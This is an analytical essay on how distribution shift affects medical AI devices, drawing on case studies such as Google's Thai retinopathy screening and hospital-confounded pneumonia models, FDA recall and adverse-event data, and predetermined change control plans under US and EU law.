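Photographs of the retina can reveal diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and around 200 retinal specialists, so patients could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. Google's system was meant to give a result within 10 minutes. It had a CE mark, which covers Thailand, but FDA clearance was still pending.

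Google's researchers had tested their diabetic retinopathy system on images from Thai patients before clinics there used it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of these images were gradable, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis, but the clinics also produced ungradable ones.

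Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that local conditions affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Some nurses took the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected images below its quality standard. Patients whose images it rejected might have to travel to a specialist, even when a nurse saw nothing wrong in the photograph. Beede and colleagues also report that nurses varied in their ability to assess photographs, so they could not fully replace the system.

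The quality standard shows that the developers knew about unclear photographs. In that sense they had declared the problem and chosen to have the system refuse such images. They left undeclared how often this would happen in ordinary clinics and how it would affect patients and staff. Both were foreseeable from the word "gradable" in their own study, and a trial run with every photograph from a few clinics would have measured them.

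A guarantee about accuracy on gradable images could have held throughout. For example, a system that refuses 20% of images and grades 95% of the rest correctly would give only 76% of patients a correct result. Adding poorly lit photographs to the training data might reduce the refusals, but better lighting could reveal lesions that no change to the model can recover from a photograph that doesn't show them.

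A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that the system could perform similarly to retina specialists in Thailand's screening programme. The study still advised health services to take clinics' surroundings and working routines into account.

### One camera for IDx-DR

The makers of IDx-DR avoided variation between cameras by limiting the system to one model, the Topcon NW400. The FDA authorized the system in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes, using photographs from that camera. The makers therefore did not have to show that IDx-DR worked with other cameras, but a clinic without an NW400 had to buy one or do without the system.

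Requiring clinics to use a specified camera makes the declared set smaller rather than making the model more robust, so the evidence can match the conditions of use much more closely. The protection depends on clinics following the rule and covers only what the rule names. A clinic with the right camera can still have a badly lit room or an inexperienced photographer.

In the Scottish study, all five of Grampian's mammography machines were the same make and model, but Mia's recall rate still tripled when their software changed. This suggests a further gap in restrictions that specify a camera but not its software, because they would allow the same kind of change.

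Restricting the system to one camera model makes its performance more predictable than in the Thai deployment, but limits access. In a country with few specialists, this could leave many patients waiting for a reading, while a wealthier clinic might only need to buy the camera.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognized the hospital

The models that Zech and colleagues trained to find pneumonia are the closest real counterpart to model A, which diagnoses patients from the scanner tag, though they were research models and harmed no patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model that could tell which of the two an X-ray came from could therefore estimate much better how likely the patient was to have pneumonia.

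A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from recognizing which hospital an image was from. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the combined test set.

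Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one had 9% and the other 1%, its score on its own test set rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Indiana had only 39 patients with pneumonia, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference there. Still, the pattern matches the calculation for models A and B.

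Nobody had declared that the link between hospital and pneumonia would stay the same, and Zech and colleagues investigated what would happen if it changed. They published their results in 2018, so no developer can now reasonably call this shift unforeseen. Declared-shift methods are also well suited to it. Developers can mark the link between disease and hospital as changeable, or balance the training data so that the hospital gives no information about the diagnosis. Either approach lowers the score on the combined test set, which might make the better model look worse to a buyer.

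Balancing prevalence doesn't remove every difference between hospitals. Models trained only at Mount Sinai or only at the NIH couldn't exploit differences in prevalence between hospitals, but each still did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana images than on images from its own hospital.

### Hindsight

None of these changes clearly counts as unforeseen, though that may be partly hindsight. A 2009 paper on image processing looks like a warning to a reader who knows that a software upgrade tripled the recall rate, but in 2016 it was one of thousands of papers.

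Requiring a paper that described the change before the failure partly guards against this bias, but it doesn't show that a sensible team would have picked out that paper. The checklist by Finlayson and colleagues has 14 questions, on changes ranging from new scanners to new diseases and how hospitals are paid. If a team in 2018 had such a list and enough money to test for five items, choosing at random would have given it a 36% chance of including the one that later caused trouble. A good team would do better than chance, but its test plan could still reasonably omit a change that was easy to name.

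Their supplement cites several earlier warnings. In a 2019 study, a model for predicting deaths in intensive care deteriorated when the hospital switched record software. In another from that year, surgeons' ink marks changed a skin-cancer detector's specificity by up to 40%. For many laboratory tests, according to a 2018 study, the time of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result. Any of these problems could have caused the next well-known failure, and the developers of a sepsis model would have had little reason to rank a pandemic above them.

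Whether a change was foreseeable also depends on how broadly it is described. "Something unexpected will happen" was foreseeable in every case, but no one could have foreseen that nurses in Michigan would be overwhelmed by alerts in April 2020. Requiring that a tester be able to reproduce the change rules out both descriptions, but people can still disagree about those in between. The Finlayson checklist includes "new diseases or other unexpected 'black swan' events". A tester can simulate a new disease that causes fever, but cannot simulate the other unexpected events without first deciding what they are.

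A fairer check would give experts only the documents that existed before deployment and ask them to list the changes they would test. The experts must not know what happened. That is impossible for the pandemic but feasible for the mammography upgrade, since few people outside the field have heard of it. If most experts listed image-processing software, the developers would have little excuse for overlooking it, but if only one in twenty did, the change would be foreseeable only in a technical sense.

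The choice of cases also favours foreseeable changes. Researchers could write about these failures because they had found a probable cause, and a cause that investigators can recognize is more likely to have appeared in earlier work. When a hospital quietly drops a failing model without learning why it failed, the case can't be classified as foreseeable or unforeseen. If unforeseen shifts are common in medicine, many may be among these unexplained failures.

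## What recall and adverse-event records can show

Official records cover many more devices than case histories, which can't show how often shift causes failure. The FDA publishes databases of recalls and of reported malfunctions and injuries. It had authorized about 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial on patients.

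### Early recalls

A recall is the removal or correction of a product that violates the laws the FDA enforces, and a correction can be as simple as a software fix. Manufacturers nearly always start recalls themselves.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 events. Each event is one recall number paired with one device, so a single fault can count several times. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier work found for all 510(k) devices.

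This early peak is real, though part of it may come from the devices' ages. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a fourth-year recall by November 2024, when the study ended. But Lee and colleagues also estimated, with a method that allows for short follow-up, that 96.6% of devices remained free of recalls after one year and 93.5% after three. About 3.4% of devices therefore had a first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year in the next two.

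An undeclared shift could explain early recalls, because a newly released device is used in many unfamiliar hospitals at once, and any difference from the test data matters immediately. But an ordinary programming error would also show up as soon as people started using the device. Slow changes in patients or equipment explain early recalls less well, since they would tend to cause trouble later.

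The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This association is also ambiguous, because a trial in real clinics can reveal both distribution shifts and programming errors, and companies that run such trials may be more careful in general.

### The causes that makers give

Lee and colleagues sorted the events by the makers' explanations. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events, and delayed or lost function for 44. Either a distribution shift or a wrong formula in the code would produce diagnostic errors.

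The FDA's own root-cause codes are no more helpful, because none of them refers to distribution shift. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted the codes for 162 recalls of AI devices. The most common was "software design", with 68 recalls (42%), followed by "under investigation by firm", with 37 (23%). If a model failed on a new scanner, its maker could reasonably choose "software design".

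The recall code closest to distribution shift is "software in the use environment", and none of the 162 AI recalls had it. But the code appears in only about 1% of recalls of software-related devices (93 of 9,639). At that rate, a set of 162 recalls would contain no instance of it about 21% of the time, so its absence isn't evidence that shifts are rare.

Individual entries are more informative. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists examples from 113 recalls of 40 devices. Many are plainly defects, such as images flipped left to right, scans sent to the wrong patient's file, a cracked probe handle and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. One device accounted for 27 of the recalls, with faults that included miscalculated radiation doses. The entry that most resembles a shift is a recall for low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis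 and treatment, but the model could have been insensitive from the start.

### Which devices makers recall sooner

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the time to recall for 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The median time to recall was 458 days. They estimated hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that a device not yet recalled is twice as likely as a comparable one to be recalled at any given moment. They also looked for safety notices makers had issued in 18 European countries.

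| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware | 4.45 | 1.92–10.66 |
| European safety notice, no FDA report | 4.28 | 1.01–13.10 |
| Reported problems with use | 3.33 | 0.97–10.71 |
| Reports with insufficient information | 3.09 | 0.90–12.87 |
| Both European notice and FDA report | 2.77 | 0.87–14.28 |
| Missing information about clinical studies | 1.39 | 0.84–3.52 |

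Only the first two intervals exclude 1, the value for no difference. Ren and colleagues counted a characteristic as raising the risk if its ratio had at least an 80% probability of being above 1, a lenient standard.

The clearest result is that makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Hardware can crack, overheat or jam, so this difference probably has little to do with distribution shift. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, and this omission may have affected their odds ratio of 2.8.

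Clinical studies made less difference to recalls than the raw figures suggest. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But for a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues' model predicts a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The method pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, so a larger benefit is possible.

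The result for problems with use could involve distribution shift, since Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when hospitals use a device in situations unlike the original ones. But the category covers any use the maker didn't expect, including simple mistakes. The analysis treats a reported problem as a fixed property of the device, whether the report came before or after the recall. A European notice may even be for the same correction as the American recall, which would make the high hazard ratio for European notices partly circular.

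These studies all start from the FDA's list of AI devices, and their samples overlap heavily, so their similar recall rates of about 5% or 6% of devices don't independently confirm each other. The rates also don't show that the other devices work well. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and such updates may be common. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. Some of those updates could have corrected a loss of accuracy without appearing in the recall database.

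### Reports of malfunctions and injuries

The FDA also collects reports of individual adverse events, and for many years stored them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals and importers must also report certain events, and anyone else may report voluntarily.

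Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices. They state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports. That is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types have 776 reports, or 82%. On either figure, a few products account for most of the reports, and one system for identifying microbes and one blood glucose monitor together account for 63%.

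The reports also lack the details needed to recognize a shift. All 943 omit where the event happened, and 32% omit the date. The researchers in Grampian traced Mia's sudden rise in recalls by comparing dates machine by machine. Someone with only the MAUDE reports could not check whether a device's errors came from hospitals with a particular scanner.

An adverse-event report can record a death that the device may not have caused. Two of the reports concern deaths, but one death was unrelated to the patient's glucose monitor, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved in the other.

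Reading the reports more closely gives some idea of how many could involve shift. *From model failure to system harm* cites a set of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm. Problems with data input accounted for 218 of the reports (82%), but most of these are not strong evidence of shift. In 203 of them, the device captured no usable data at all, mostly because of mechanical trouble such as scanner arms that moved unexpectedly. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

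That leaves 15 reports of flawed data, such as images with artefacts, and 25 of errors by the algorithm itself. Even if all 40 came from a shift, they would be only 15% of the total. The true share is probably lower, since some of the 40 describe worn parts or wrong calculations.

Another 18 reports (7%) described problems with how people used the device. Ten of these involved harm, about four times the rate for reports about the device itself (33 of 248). In five cases, people having a heart attack received a normal reading from a home heart monitor, which detects irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. The label excluded this use, so the device could have met a guarantee covering its declared uses and still wrongly reassured these people.

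A Reuters investigation, published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 reports (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

### Why a gradual loss of accuracy goes unreported

Babic and colleagues explain why these databases would miss many shifts even if everyone followed the rules. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. A device that works correctly should produce this result for about one in five such patients. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high. This error is visible only across many patients, but the reporting system collects events one at a time.

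The same would happen with model B after the new image-processing software. It would give a wrong answer for 20 of every 50 patients instead of 10, and each error would look like the ones its maker had said to expect. A hospital would notice the change only if somebody confirmed the diagnoses and counted the errors.

The reporting rules give nobody a reason to file a report when a hospital begins to treat older people or the relation between symptoms and disease changes, because a change in the patients isn't itself an adverse event. Doctors may also stop looking at a tool they find useless, without telling the maker. Such changes are even easier to miss when no doctor checks the result. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that hospitals can no longer compare the AI's reading with a radiologist's if no radiologist reads the image. It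 expects adverse-event reports to be an inadequate substitute for that comparison, because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

A new database will not close this gap. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for adverse-event reports on all the products it regulates, and scheduled it to replace MAUDE by the end of May. The platform publishes reports in real time and should be easier to search, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change the requirements for submitting reports. Babic and colleagues propose adding regular reports on changes in the conditions of use.

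### Reports without a count of uses

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times people used the device, which the databases don't contain. After a maker added AI to a navigation system for sinus surgery, the number of reports rose from 8 to at least 100, according to Tuoi Tre News. Without the number of operations before and after the change, nobody can say how much of this rise reflects a higher failure rate. The system's current owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

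Incomplete reporting adds further uncertainty. The expected number of reports is

N × p × r,

where N is the number of uses, p is the share of uses that end in failure, and r is the share of failures that somebody notices and reports. Ten reports from 100,000 uses would mean one failure in 10,000 if people reported them all. If they reported only 1%, the same ten reports would mean one failure in 100.

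The mix of failure types in the database can also mislead, because r differs between types. Suppose a device breaks down 100 times a year and also gives 100 wrong answers because of a shift. If users report half of the breakdowns and 1% of the wrong answers, the database will contain 50 reports of breakdowns and one of a wrong answer. Shift then accounts for half of the failures but only 2% of the reports. The 15% ceiling calculated above therefore applies to the reports and puts no limit on the share of failures that come from shift.

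A small number of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Babic and colleagues mention a patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Reports are more useful as warnings, since a cluster of similar complaints can prompt an investigation. They can't supply the failure rate needed to answer the two-worlds argument, and *From model failure to system harm* finds no single estimate of AI-related harm in the literature based on a count of uses.

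### What public summaries disclose

An outsider can't tell whether a recall resulted from an undeclared shift without knowing what the maker had declared. The most accessible source is the summary that the FDA publishes when it authorizes a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries of 691 devices authorized up to July 2023. The summaries omitted patients' demographic characteristics for 660 devices (95.5%) and the number of study sites for 564 (81.6%). Where summaries gave the number of sites, the median was four.

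Disclosure has improved in some respects. Bias assessments, such as separate results by age or sex, appeared for 19.3% of the devices authorized from 2021 on, up from 2.5% of earlier ones. But *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including robustness. It found no relevant evidence in 586, and none of the remaining 519 covered all six principles. The search began with keywords, so it may have missed summaries that describe suitable tests in other words.

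A summary that mentions a clinical study may provide little evidence of how a device performs in new hospitals. Ren and colleagues found clinical performance studies for 505 of their 903 devices. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of the study. Most of the other studies probably used existing records or images, which may come from the same hospitals as the training data.

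Makers may have given the FDA more detail than the summaries contain, so a summary that lists no scanners doesn't prove that nobody tested any.

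## Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

Some FDA summaries list changes that the maker plans to make to the device itself. The list comes from a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a maker can submit with a device. The plan names future modifications, such as retraining the model on more data, and sets out how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new submission for each one.

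### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in an April 2019 discussion paper on AI software. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker who wants to change it significantly usually has to make a new submission. This process suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its maker could improve every few months.

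Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to all kinds of device, with or without AI. The FDA may authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't use a plan to get an unfinished device authorized.

The law also limits how an unreviewed change can affect the clearance of other devices. In a 510(k) submission, the older device used for comparison must be the version the FDA reviewed, not one its maker has since modified under a plan. A modified version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

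The FDA published its detailed recommendations in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued them under the same title in August 2025. They are not binding, and in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that plans are optional. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since published a common framework, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), with the same three parts. The framework creates no legal requirements, and some countries may not accept such plans.

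### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy on the same type of input, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group within the original patient population. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker also states whether software or a person will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

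The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes acceptance criteria, the results a modified model has to achieve. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparing it only with the version before it could miss a gradual decline, because ten updates that each lost one percentage point of accuracy would together lose ten points.

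If a modified model fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and leaving the change out.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests address the risks. It also covers the combined effects of the changes. For example, retraining a model to do better on older patients could affect its accuracy on a scanner that the maker added a year earlier.

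### Steps before each change

A maker with an authorized plan goes through three steps before changing the device.

1. Check whether the description of modifications includes the change. If it doesn't, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change will probably need a new submission.
2. If the change is on the list, develop and test it as the protocol specifies. A maker who departs from the protocol's methods or misses its acceptance criteria will probably need a new submission too.
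3. If the change passes, release it, document it in the company's quality system, and update the labelling and inform users as the plan requires.

The FDA illustrates these steps with hypothetical devices, such as software that analyses photographs of skin lesions and originally worked with a single camera. Its plan allows the maker to add phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker tests two more phones, finds equivalent performance and adds them without a new submission. But the maker would need a new submission to add a thermal camera, which the plan doesn't mention, or to sell a version for patients to use themselves.

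In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a patient group named in the plan. However, it has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission even though the plan listed the change. If a maker released such an update without a new submission, the device would generally be adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA could seek its seizure or a court order.

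### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorized it with a predetermined change control plan through the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve's diagnostic model under that plan.

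One document in the plan specified the types of modification allowed, and another, called the algorithm change protocol, specified how to make and test them. The updated model had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in more than one of the retraining, tuning and final test sets. The maker also had to confirm that the new version did not perform meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

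The plan thus permitted the release of a new version of the diagnostic model without another FDA review, as long as that version met the targets. A version for a different disease would have needed a new submission, because a plan can't extend a device's intended use.

All of these conditions concern the model and the data used to build and test it. They would be the same whether the maker retrained the model because it had a better method or because hospitals had changed their scanners.

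### Changes to the device and changes in the world

A guarantee against declared shifts keeps the model f fixed and varies the conditions of use within the declared set U:

E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ≤ c for every Q in U.

A change control plan varies the model instead. Let F be the collection of models that the maker could produce through the listed modifications, and let T be the distribution that the test data come from. In simplified form, the maker may release a model f from F if testing indicates that

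E_T[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ≤ c.

Real plans usually have several criteria, such as one for sensitivity and one for specificity, but these too are measured on T. U describes what may happen at the hospital and F describes what the maker may do to the device, so permitting more modifications does not enlarge U.

| | Conditions of use stay the same | Conditions of use change |
|---|---|---|
| Device stays the same | The original authorization applies | The plan calls for no new test unless the change triggers retraining |
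| Device changes | The plan's tests apply directly | The tests are informative only if their data reflect the new conditions |

Suppose model B, the X-ray model that relies on the lesion, has an authorized plan when a hospital installs the new image-processing software. Nobody has modified B, so there is no change to check against the plan's list, and the maker can follow the plan while the error doubles.

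The two kinds of declaration overlap when a plan covers new scanners. Adding a scanner to the list of compatible equipment is a change to the device that anticipates a change at the hospital. This is better than a general claim of robustness to "other scanners" if the maker tests each new model before adding it, as in the FDA's example with the phones. But the plan covers only equipment that the maker decides to add. In Grampian, a software upgrade to mammography machines already in use tripled Mia's recall rate.

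In these plans, the device's intended use, meaning the patients and settings it is for, comes closest to a declared set. The FDA recommends test data that represent both. It also suggests that manufacturers explain how they will keep the data relevant as scanners, clinical practice, patients and diseases change. However, the tests still measure average performance, not worst-case performance. The guidance cites a 2020 article by Subbaswamy on models that are stable under shift, but only as one of several discussions of the 2019 proposal.

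### How a shift leads to a repair

In an authorized plan, a shift in real-world conditions is mainly a reason to retrain the model. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state what will trigger retraining, such as data drift, a fixed schedule, or the arrival of enough new data. If drift is the trigger, someone first has to notice it. The manufacturer then collects recent cases, establishes the correct diagnoses, and retrains, tests, and releases the model. The plan removes the wait for a new FDA review, but patients are exposed to the shift until the retrained model is released.

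The FDA also recommends that makers describe how they will monitor a device after an update. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, a separate 2025 draft guidance includes plans for detecting drift.

A repair listed in a plan can work even when nobody foresaw the cause of the problem. Suppose Mia had been on the US market with a plan that let its maker set a separate threshold for each site and software version, subject to limits on recalls and missed cancers. The maker could have introduced the separate thresholds that reduced recalls in Grampian as soon as they passed the tests, even if the plan didn't mention the upgrade there. Retraining on recent patients can likewise be listed without predicting why it will be needed. Developers may be able to list the few repairs they would be likely to try, even though they can't list everything that might go wrong at a hospital.

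Other repairs would fall outside any realistic plan. If the Michigan sepsis model had been an authorized device, and its developers had found in April 2020 that it needed a COVID test result as an input, they would probably have had to make a new submission. A plan can include some new inputs, but it has to name them, and nobody could have named that test in 2019.

While the maker prepares it, hospitals still have the old version, as they do when a listed modification fails its tests. Keeping the old version is normally a safe default because there is evidence to support it, but after a shift it may be giving wrong answers. Reversing an update, another precaution the FDA suggests considering, has the same drawback. Section 515C allows the FDA to require a notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan, and a hospital can always switch the device off, as Michigan did, but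 neither step repairs the model.

### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The earliest plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

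The researchers also looked for four elements in what was publicly reported about each plan.

| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

As with other FDA summaries, an element missing from the public summary may still be in the plan itself. The guidance recommends that public documents summarize the planned modifications, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will be told about changes. That list does not include the impact assessment. However, about one plan in ten had no public list of modifications, so an outsider could not tell what its maker was allowed to change.

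Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices. Makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that the process is open to non-experts, and the researchers conclude that other barriers remain unidentified. Some makers may forgo plans because they don't expect to change their devices enough to justify the extra work. The figures count plans rather than updates, so they don't show how often makers have used their plans or whether the updated devices work better.

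### Faster repairs and tests fixed in advance

The main argument for the plans is speed. Suppose hospitals with the new image-processing software send model B 1,000 images a week, and B now makes 400 mistakes on them instead of 200. Each week without a repair then adds 200 wrong answers. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from a surgical society, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay such improvements. But the plans also make the first submission more complicated for both the maker and the regulator, according to the IMDRF document.

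Fixing the acceptance criteria in advance also makes the tests more credible. A company that has already paid for an update has a reason to choose the measure that makes the update look best. Under a plan, the company commits to the measure, the method and the pass mark before it has any results.

This protection is weaker if the company can keep testing new updates until one passes. Suppose an update with no real benefit has a 5% chance of appearing significantly better in a test. If the company tests ten such updates, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The FDA therefore suggests that companies that plan to reuse test data explain how they will prevent the reuse from biasing the results.

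The argument against the plans is that their tests reflect what the maker and the FDA foresaw when they agreed on them, so a harmful update can pass them after an unforeseen shift. Suppose that 5% of the test images come from the new image-processing software and the plan allows any version of model B whose overall error is no higher than the original's.

| | Ordinary images (95%) | New software (5%) | Overall error |
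|---|---|---|---|
| Original model B | 20% | 40% | 21.0% |
| Updated model B | 18% | 60% | 20.1% |

The update passes, although it now performs worse than chance on images from the new software. Separate results for those images would reveal the problem. The FDA recommends testing high-risk subgroups and mentions image acquisition method as one basis for choosing them. But the maker has to know that the software version matters before it can treat those images as a subgroup.

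The test can also block a good repair. Suppose another update cuts the error on images from the new software from 40% to 25%, but raises it on older images from 20% to 24%. If the protocol uses a test set collected before the software existed, the update fails, and patients at hospitals with the new software still face a 40% error rate. Recent test data would help, and the FDA suggests replacing or supplementing old data for this reason. The maker could also release the update only at hospitals with the new software, if the plan allows different versions at different sites.

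How serious these weaknesses are depends on what would happen without a plan. If the maker would otherwise submit each update to the FDA, reviewers could ask about problems found since the first authorization and might catch the harmful update in the table, though they would still depend largely on the maker's data. If the maker would leave the device alone to avoid the work of a submission, there would be no new test, and the model would keep making twice as many mistakes on images from the new software. It is hard to say which case is more common, because the sample has only 43 plans and no published study compares updates made with and without a plan.

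A manufacturer could reduce the risk by adding a step to the protocol. Before each update, it would list what had changed at the hospitals since the previous update and test the new version separately under each of those conditions. The tests could then cover shifts that nobody had foreseen at authorization, as long as someone had noticed them since.

### Predetermined changes in EU law

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares the FDA's plans with a similar provision in the EU's AI Act. A high-risk AI system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification". The Act exempts changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

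The Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. "Retraining on new data" might be enough, or the provider might have to state the sources of the data, the limits of the change and the criteria for accepting it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow. The term "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate medical device law, so a maker may have to judge the same update under two standards.

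This exception, like the American one, concerns changes to the system. It does not cover a hospital's new scanner, because the provider did not make that change. But Article 13 of the AI Act also addresses changes in the world, under the term "foreseeable circumstances". A manufacturer in Europe may therefore have to list the planned changes to its device and also describe conditions that could make it less accurate. It could then test the planned changes under those conditions.

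### When another company changes the model

A plan assumes that the maker controls when its device changes. This may not be true of a device built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company develops and updates. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on such devices in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and does not propose a change of policy. The question still mostly concerns future products, since MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

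According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of ways to handle changes to these devices, from having the maker only document a change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorization first. Change control plans are one possible mechanism for changes the maker can anticipate. The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes to another company's model and evaluate their effect on safety.

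To a device maker, an unannounced change of this kind resembles a shift in the world because it comes from outside and may go unnoticed, but it changes the device itself. A plan could list a move to the next version of the foundation model, with tests the device must pass first. It could not simply allow whatever version comes next. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

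Such a plan would work only if the maker could keep the old version until the new one had passed. If the developer withdraws the old version and the new one fails, the maker may have to take the device out of use. A contract could require the developer to keep each version available for a set period, which would give the maker time to test the next one or find another model.

The maker also needs to know what has changed. The FDA has suggested letting a foundation model's developer voluntarily file confidential details with the agency, which device makers could refer to in their submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The file could help the FDA's reviewers, but a maker that can't see the confidential part would still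 have to find problems through its own tests.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice on how to regulate these devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from a business federation whose members include both device makers and foundation model developers. The letter supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, and warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. If the FDA applied the same two measures to changes in an underlying model, updating the model behind a tool that can initiate clinical orders would require stricter testing than updating one behind a tool that only gives patients information.

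## The analogy with goal misgeneralization

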